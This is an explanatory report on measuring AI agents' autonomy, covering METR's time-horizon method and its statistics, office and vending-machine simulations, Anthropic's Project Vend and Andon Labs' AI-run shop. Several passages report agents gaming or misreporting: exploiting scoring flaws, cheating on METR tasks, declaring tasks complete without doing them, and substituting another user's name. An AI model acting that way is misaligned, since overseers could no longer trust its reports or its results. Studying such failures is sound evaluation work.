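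Newer tests are designed to include some of what earlier ones lack. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows in which testers plant misleading records and then check the final state of the simulated applications. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that a system can use what it learned from one assignment in the next. The same paper also describes ClawMark, in which the online services an agent relies on change during a job that lasts several days.

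Systems that need supervision may still save a lot of labour. Suppose a professional lets a model try a seven-hour task once, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. If 47.6% of the results are acceptable, as with Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval, an average task takes her 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours, or about 4.7 hours instead of seven. On the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators took an average of 11 minutes to check a result, the same method would have saved about half an hour on a 29-hour project with Manus. With Fable 5 it would save over four hours, although checking will probably take longer as flaws become harder to find.

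## Tasks measured by how long they take a person

Pass rates from two work-sample tests can't be compared directly, because each depends on which jobs the testers chose. METR's time horizon is an attempt at a common scale. A two-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this doesn't mean the agent works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

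### Timing people and running agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's 2025 post. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer) takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

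METR got most of these times by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and together they spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful ones, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to a single very slow attempt. For 21 tasks it had no usable human attempts, so researchers estimated the time.

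Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how fast the finished code runs. An attempt at one of these tasks counted as a success if it reached the target set for the human participants or, for the eight-hour research tasks, the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

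### The formula

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe each agent's decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale (one on which each doubling takes up the same distance). The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a large β means that success falls off sharply beyond the horizon. A computer finds the h and β that best match the agent's record.

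Anyone who knows those two numbers can calculate the horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is the same equation solved for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is ¼.

METR says that an agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is somewhere between completing half of them every time and completing each one half the time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique of METR's work, found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability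 given by METR's curve, that figure would have been about 60%. Running the agent again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The slope follows from the ratio between them:

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

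With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. A 40-hour task, a full working week for a person, is 2,400 minutes, or 8.3 times Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Raising 8.3 to the power 0.585 gives 3.45, so Opus 4.5's predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.45), or about 22%. This is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. (These are minutes of human working time.) The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula is

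p = (½)^(t/h)

and the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that gives 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27. Both curves in the table pass through the same 50% point.

| Time the task takes a person | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
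| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

If METR's two estimates are right, Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, and should do much better than predicted on long ones. One explanation is that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task, because an agent that gets through the early part has probably understood the job. Another is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. As Ord himself pointed out, a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain at least part of the pattern.

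Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, and found that the rate fell for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and gave up his hypothesis. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because the unusually large gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons suggested that its failure rate should decline faster than other models', yet it seemed to decline about as fast. He thought this might be noise, since there was so little data on any one model.

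The curve can't safely be extended to 99% reliability, because different formulas give very different results. For Opus 4.5, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while the constant-rate formula gives about four minutes. Comparing how well the curves fit the data doesn't show which one to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

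In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explains that better evidence would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The lack of this evidence matters to employers because, as Kwa notes, some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

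### How the timed people did

The people whose times define the scale often failed too. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, excluding tasks that take a few seconds. Ord estimates from a graph in Kwa and colleagues' paper that the human success rate was about 50% on 90-minute tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks.

If the results are taken literally, these people had a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes. On the same original suite, METR put GPT-4o (2024) at about nine minutes, o3 (April 2025) at 94 minutes, and Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. By that comparison, the best agents went from a tenth of the human horizon to three times the human horizon in about 18 months.

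The comparison understates people's ability, because Kwa says they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so METR left their failures out of its time estimates. People's success rate also fell more slowly than the models' as tasks got longer. Hamilton found that people's failure rate declined faster during a task than any leading model's, which may mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes. However, the human results combine people of different ability, and Ord notes that this alone would make the decline in their success rate look slower. The evidence clearly supports the view that agents were less capable than skilled people in 2024, but for self-contained software tasks of a few hours, it no longer clearly supports that view for late 2025.

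### The trend from 2024 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of frontier systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's GPT-2, the first system in the series, had a horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 systems. The table gives the new values for five of them, and METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

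| System | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |

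In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, lowering recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. Only the value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 64-fold in about 18 months, or one doubling about every three months. METR estimates that it has doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Part of the speed comes from the choice of tasks, as the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite. The new suite lowered the scores of older systems, such as GPT-4, and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

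Progress since early 2026 is harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that model as the last point on the chart. The series therefore can't show whether growth sped up or slowed over the summer.

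Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from the systems' results and compared it with how long the task takes people. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems, but difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4o's horizon of five minutes was within that range, so some of the fast growth after it probably required less improvement than the chart suggests.

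Their analysis also supports METR in one respect. When they calculated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. The chart seems to show accurately which systems are more able and by how much, even where the minutes are doubtful.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. METR found that steady exponential growth fit the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that accelerates towards infinity). *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post by the statistician Jonas Moss, argues that the data can't settle the question. Forecasts depend heavily on the shape. Kwa notes that one well-known forecast of when AI will automate coding moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on how strongly the growth accelerates.

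The AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. For cyber tasks, the institute used METR's method and found that the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. It estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months and treats that as an upper bound. Experts estimated the lengths of both the software and cyber tasks, so these lengths are less reliable than METR's timed ones. The institute also sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Also in 2025, a model first completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

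These series make it very unlikely that the growth is limited to METR's tasks. They don't confirm how fast the growth is, because the two organisations use different tasks of different lengths.

### More time on the same problem

RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts on these tasks under different time limits. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

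The ratio of the agents' score to the people's thus fell by a factor of eight, from 4 to ½, between the shorter and longer time limits. The agents quickly produced a good solution but improved it little in the remaining time, while the people kept improving theirs. This is probably the clearest example of the pattern that led METR and others to call the systems of that time knowledgeable but not autonomous.

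Later models have removed at least part of that human advantage. METR's current suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, which an agent passes by matching the average person who worked for about eight hours. Opus 4.5 passed four of them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, passed the same four in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These results don't show whether agents or people would do better given 32 hours.

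All five tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task in the suite, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at this type of problem, in which an agent tries to improve a measured result. Even so, leaving out the handful of public tasks cuts the model's headline horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

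### Few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid human timing and depend on an expert's estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, a range that mattered in 2025. The post argues that because the topics of these tasks are public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

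This scarcity makes the estimates very imprecise. The 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) in the worked example has a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He is more confident in the long-run trend, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the systems' estimates in the same direction.

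The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably rank there partly because someone overestimated them, so an agent that completes a supposed 20-hour task may have done work that would take a person ten hours. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from zero to 60% remains possible.

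A model's horizon also depends on how METR handles surprising failures. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes, and these failures flatten the logistic curve. METR tested the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model was credited with more successes.

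METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, which weakens the comparison with Ord's model for Opus 4.5. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of about 60 minutes, so the mismatch would nearly disappear. Hamilton's finding that every model's failure rate declines is therefore stronger evidence against a constant rate than the result for any single model. The estimated 22% success rate on a 40-hour task is equally sensitive to the choice of curve, because it depends on the same shallow slope.

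### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and everything needed to do them, so people and agents start with the same information. Real work usually requires knowledge of earlier decisions, conversations and code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and it has some evidence of how much difference that knowledge can make.

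Kwa and colleagues had both outside contractors and maintainers attempt a few real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, but less often than it predicts from the maintainers' times. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work by somebody who knows the code. That would also help explain why AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial.

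The researchers also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task or a resource is limited. On tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In failed runs, they struggled particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information without being pointed to it. However, their results improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, though the suite covers only a limited range of messiness.

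Automatic scoring also overstates what agents can do. In follow-up work, METR found that their performance drops substantially when the work is judged as a whole instead of by a program. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable as it stands. In METR's developer study, for example, some agents left out required documentation and tests, which a maintainer would have had to add before accepting their code.

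Some agents also pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious ones. That decision can change a model's horizon. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the cheating, and considered none of them robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

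Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Kwa later wrote that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to see and operate a screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes in screen work.

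In some fields the method cannot produce a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the professional and compared each model's pass rates across the groups. The rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. In METR's formula, this is a slope of zero or below, so there is no length at which success falls to 50%. Most of the models passed so few projects that their slopes are very uncertain. The slope for Claude Fable 5 is less uncertain because it passed about 38 projects, an automation rate of 15.8%.

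The center's examples suggest why human time is a poor guide to AI success in such a mixed collection of tasks. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, even when a professional could do so quickly, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from METR's own tests of video understanding and from a large study of tasks across the labour market, where human time was a weak predictor of AI success. Knowing that a model has a 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't tell a client whether it could complete an animation that would take a person 12 hours, or even 20 minutes.

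## Long trials in open-ended settings

In METR's timed tasks, an agent works on one problem, submits a result and stops. Several groups have given agents jobs more like running a shop, where earlier decisions affect later ones. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock in March has less money in April, and a customer who got a discount once will ask for another. In these trials, the agent pursues a goal over many steps, and suppliers, customers or colleagues react to what it does.

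Running a small shop takes little specialist knowledge, so an agent that fails at it probably lacks autonomous capability rather than knowledge. The agents of 2024 and 2025 managed most of the individual steps, and some of their runs went very well, but they were unreliable over a whole run.

### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in an imaginary software company, in areas such as programming, project management, human resources and finance. The agent has a browser, a code editor, a command line and access to the company's internal sites for code, files, planning and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks require information that only a colleague can supply.

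Each task has several checkpoints that earn points, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of about $4 per task. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 8.6%.

Xu and colleagues also give a partial-credit score, half of which is the share of points earned and half of which depends on full completion. Gemini scored 39.3%, so it must have earned about 48% of the points overall and about a quarter of them on the tasks it failed. Most of its failed tasks were therefore not close to complete, although an agent that gets stuck early also loses points for later steps it might have managed.

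Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier, such as filling in a spreadsheet after asking several colleagues for figures. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private. Agents that read web pages as text often failed even at the trivial step of closing the office software's welcome message.

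No people took the test, so we can't tell how far 30% is below an office worker's level. Margondai and colleagues put the human level at 100% in a chart because people do such tasks routinely. That is probably too high, since even the skilled people METR timed failed about half of their attempts.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent a much longer job with simpler steps. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers through web searches, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second agent when to restock the machine or collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, product variety, weather and the day of the week.

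A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs. One person, with no more preparation than the models, played once for five hours.

| Operator | Runs | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
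| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

Claude's average final net worth was 2.6 times the human's, but only three of its five runs increased its net worth. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three good runs must have averaged almost $3,400. Claude sold nothing in its worst run. In its best, it tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player had missed.

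Even the good runs look less impressive when measured by cash alone. Of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in the bank. Claude's most valuable run scored well because its unsold stock kept growing. It ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in storage. In cash, Claude and the human did about equally well.

Andon Labs has since extended the test with Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes both and introduces a newer benchmark of the same type, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so newer tests measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

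### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

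Claudius lost money. Its worst loss came from selling metal cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

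Six months later, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The shop had added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It still had to check with a person before every purchase, because Anthropic gave it no means of paying.

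Better models probably helped, but the trial can't show by how much, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

It was less impressed with a second agent, installed as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

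In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's models. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a credit card, hired two employees after phone interviews, and found painters and a builder. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German article on the first five months, adds that Luna controlled the banking, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota. By September a little over $60,000 was left, and the shop had taken in about $20,000.

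Luna relies on people for more than physical work. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits, legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the worker's pay. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs therefore overstates Luna's independence when he describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026).

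The published figures also suggest that the $100,000 budget didn't cover all of the shop's costs. The budget fell by almost $40,000 and the shop took in about $20,000, so Luna spent at most about $60,000. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months, and the AI model cost about $20,000. That leaves roughly $2,500 for stock, furniture, painting and five months' wages, which is far too little. Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills separately, and the shop's true losses are probably much larger than the fall in its budget.

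In AI Village, teams of agents work on challenges such as raising money for a charity. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* cites AI Village and Project Vend as evidence that agents have surprising weaknesses outside tightly controlled tests. The sum raised would be a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on how many people hear about the appeal and how generous they are.

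### Choosing experiments

Researchers also must make a long series of decisions, each depending on earlier results. *TasteVal*, the test in which experts read up on a field before they began, isolates this part of research. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes and runs the program and reports the result, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing time on each of eight machine-learning problems. The human experts had the same limits and coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8.

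The main measure is the compute multiplier, which in the simplest case is

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it.

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the best expert would have needed about 7% of o1's computing time to match its result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.14 on the four problems for which *TasteVal* gives its figure. These results support the claim that 2024–2025 systems were more knowledgeable than experts but less autonomous, because models were by then outscoring scientists on GPQA. Everyone used the same coding agent, so the older models' weaker programming can't explain the gap.

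The gap closed quickly as the frontier models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reached 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured against the best expert's attempt at each problem. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The experts may keep an advantage in less structured research. In these trials, people had already chosen the problems, and the Researcher could have each attempt scored quickly and accurately. When the testers withheld the scores for four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

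*TasteVal* also used a language model to judge how original the work was. None of the 540 model submissions examined had a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The lack of new components therefore doesn't distinguish models from experts on these problems.

### How the runs went wrong

The systems fail in four overlapping ways: they lose track of the situation, forget earlier decisions, give in to bad requests and misjudge their own work.

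Losing track of the situation caused the most dramatic failures. In Vending-Bench, several agents tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date and failed because the goods had not yet arrived. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude announced that the business had closed and, when the $2 daily fee continued, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

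Project Vend had similar episodes. In the first phase, Claudius told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In the second, Claudius and its manager sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions. Such complete breakdowns seem to have become rarer. Reports of Andon Market's first five months describe nothing comparable, but they describe a serious lapse in which Luna scheduled no staff and the shop closed for three days.

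Forgetting hasn't declined in the same way. In Vending-Bench, an agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. Claude wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one. Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

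Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns in their test. Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across nine models, the day sales stopped was barely correlated with the day memory filled up (0.167, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. This is good evidence that the agents weren't failing simply because they had a growing amount of text to read. But it doesn't rule out forgetting, because once the memory is full, the agent loses its oldest messages every day and depends on its notes.

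Claudius was also easy to talk into bad decisions. In the first phase, employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away a metal cube. In the second, it and its manager were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed him and soon announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters who also tested the system got it to give away its entire stock.

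Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave more like an obliging friend than a shopkeeper. Luna still shows some of this leniency. etailment reports that employees were late 27 times without a warning, which may be poor management or kindness. Petersson approves of Luna's friendliness, though he says more ruthless models have made more money in tests. Luna's patience with lateness is weak evidence of how easily it can be manipulated, since tolerating a late employee is very different from giving stock away to a stranger. Repeating the reporters' test with a late-2026 model would be much more informative.

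Agents also misjudged their work or took shortcuts. In TheAgentCompany, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it gave a different user that person's name. By 2026, such crude shortcuts were less common in some tests. *TasteVal*'s automated auditor found no rule-breaking in the leading models' final submissions, although the testers had designed the tasks to discourage it. However, GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated on some of METR's timed tasks.

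The best human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. Luna's business forecast was too optimistic. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after opening, the shop was still losing money.

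However, newer models make better use of a long run. In *TasteVal*, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours of computing time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 mostly made small adjustments to their first working solution.

### Few runs and unrecorded help

In its best Vending-Bench run, a 2024 Claude model managed a simulated business well for months, and in its worst it abandoned the business within weeks. These runs prove that both outcomes are possible, but a handful of runs provides very little evidence of how often either happens. Two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 5% to 85%, and even five successes in five runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

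It can be easier to tell why a system fails than how often it fails. Claude, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made the same mistake about deliveries, which makes a general weakness a more likely explanation than bad luck. But a shared mistake may also come from a quirk of the test. All three would have looked more reliable in a simulation where goods arrived at dawn.

The human comparison is even weaker because it rests on a single run by one person. That person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played, which is plausible but would take more runs to confirm.

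A further problem with the real shops is that people helped to run them. An agent's decisions are less autonomous if people advise or rescue it, but not if they only do physical work that it orders and pays for, such as restocking a fridge. Claudius's instructions said that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free, so the shop's accounts included the physical work but not the advice. In the second phase, employees stopped the onion contract and the project's overseers removed the false chief executive. Anthropic says that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", but it doesn't report how often people intervened or how many hours they spent.

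Without a record of human corrections, a profit can't be credited to the agent alone. An agent that earns $200 in a week after one correction is much closer to working independently than one that earns the same after thirty. People can also make an agent look worse than it is. Anthropic's employees deliberately tried to trick Claudius, and most shops have few customers who do that.

Testers could record every intervention, including what prompted it, how long it took and whether the agent had asked for it. They could also use Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation to find the least help the agent needs. That would work well in a simulation, but testers cannot always withhold help in a real business. Andon Labs, for example, legally employs Luna's staff, so it has to correct breaches of labour law even if doing so spoils the experiment.

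## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

In Project Vend, Claudius needed a person's approval for every purchase, and this rule would have applied however well it ran the shop. Whoever deploys an agent decides what it may do without approval, and several groups have collected evidence of these decisions from usage logs, published software, product documents and surveys.

Most of this evidence shows that people gave 2025 agents small tasks or checked their work often. It is harder to tell whether the agents could have been trusted with more autonomy. A user may approve every step because the agent has made mistakes before, or because they never changed the default setting.

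In an early look at chatbot use, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57% of Claude's use was collaboration with a person and 43% was Claude doing the task directly. By September 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, more users were trusting Claude with entire tasks. But someone who has a chatbot write a whole letter still decides whether to send it, so agents that can send the letter themselves are a better test of how much control people give up.

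### Anthropic's records of its own agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. One is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Each call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably group the calls into complete jobs or tell real work from a simulation. The sample also counts each call separately, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email.

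The other source is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish. Claude Code is a single product used overwhelmingly for software, which is easier to check than most work because people can run it. For both sources, Claude itself judged factors such as how complex a task was and whether a person was involved, and privacy rules prevent staff from inspecting the underlying data. The newsletter Latent Space notes that nobody else has some of these measurements, so outsiders can't easily check them.

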